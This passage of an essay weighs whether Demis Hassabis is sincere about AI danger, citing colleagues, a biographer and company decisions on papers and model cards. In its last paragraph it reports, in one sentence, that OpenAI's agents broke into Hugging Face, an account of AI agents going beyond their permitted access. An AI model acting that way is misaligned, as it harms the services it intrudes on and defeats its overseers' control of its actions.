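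The evidence favours the view that Hassabis is sincere. He was worried about AI before he had a company, he told Mallaby what he tells the public, and people who know him well vouch for him. The LessWrong post quotes David Silver, a longtime colleague, who thought Hassabis was sincere about his horror of manipulating others. Silver added that it was hard for someone so charismatic to avoid controlling people. In Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?*, Mallaby says that Hassabis wants to be good and struggles with it, because he is bringing the world a technology that will hurt some people. These witnesses are not neutral, since Silver worked with him for years and Mallaby depended on his cooperation. But nobody has produced a leaked email in which Hassabis dismisses the danger or admits to a much higher estimate of it than he gives in public.

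The company's incentives are evident in edited papers, a late model card and a dropped pledge. Hassabis approved or defended some of these decisions and had nothing to do with others. He can be sincere and still give a misleading impression if his company decides which of his laboratory's findings the public sees.

Whether the danger is real does not depend on Hassabis's motives. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of them, and even complete sincerity on his part would not bring anyone closer to knowing how to control a machine more capable than its makers. His motives matter more when outsiders have to take his word for something, such as the results of unpublished tests, than when they can check the evidence themselves.
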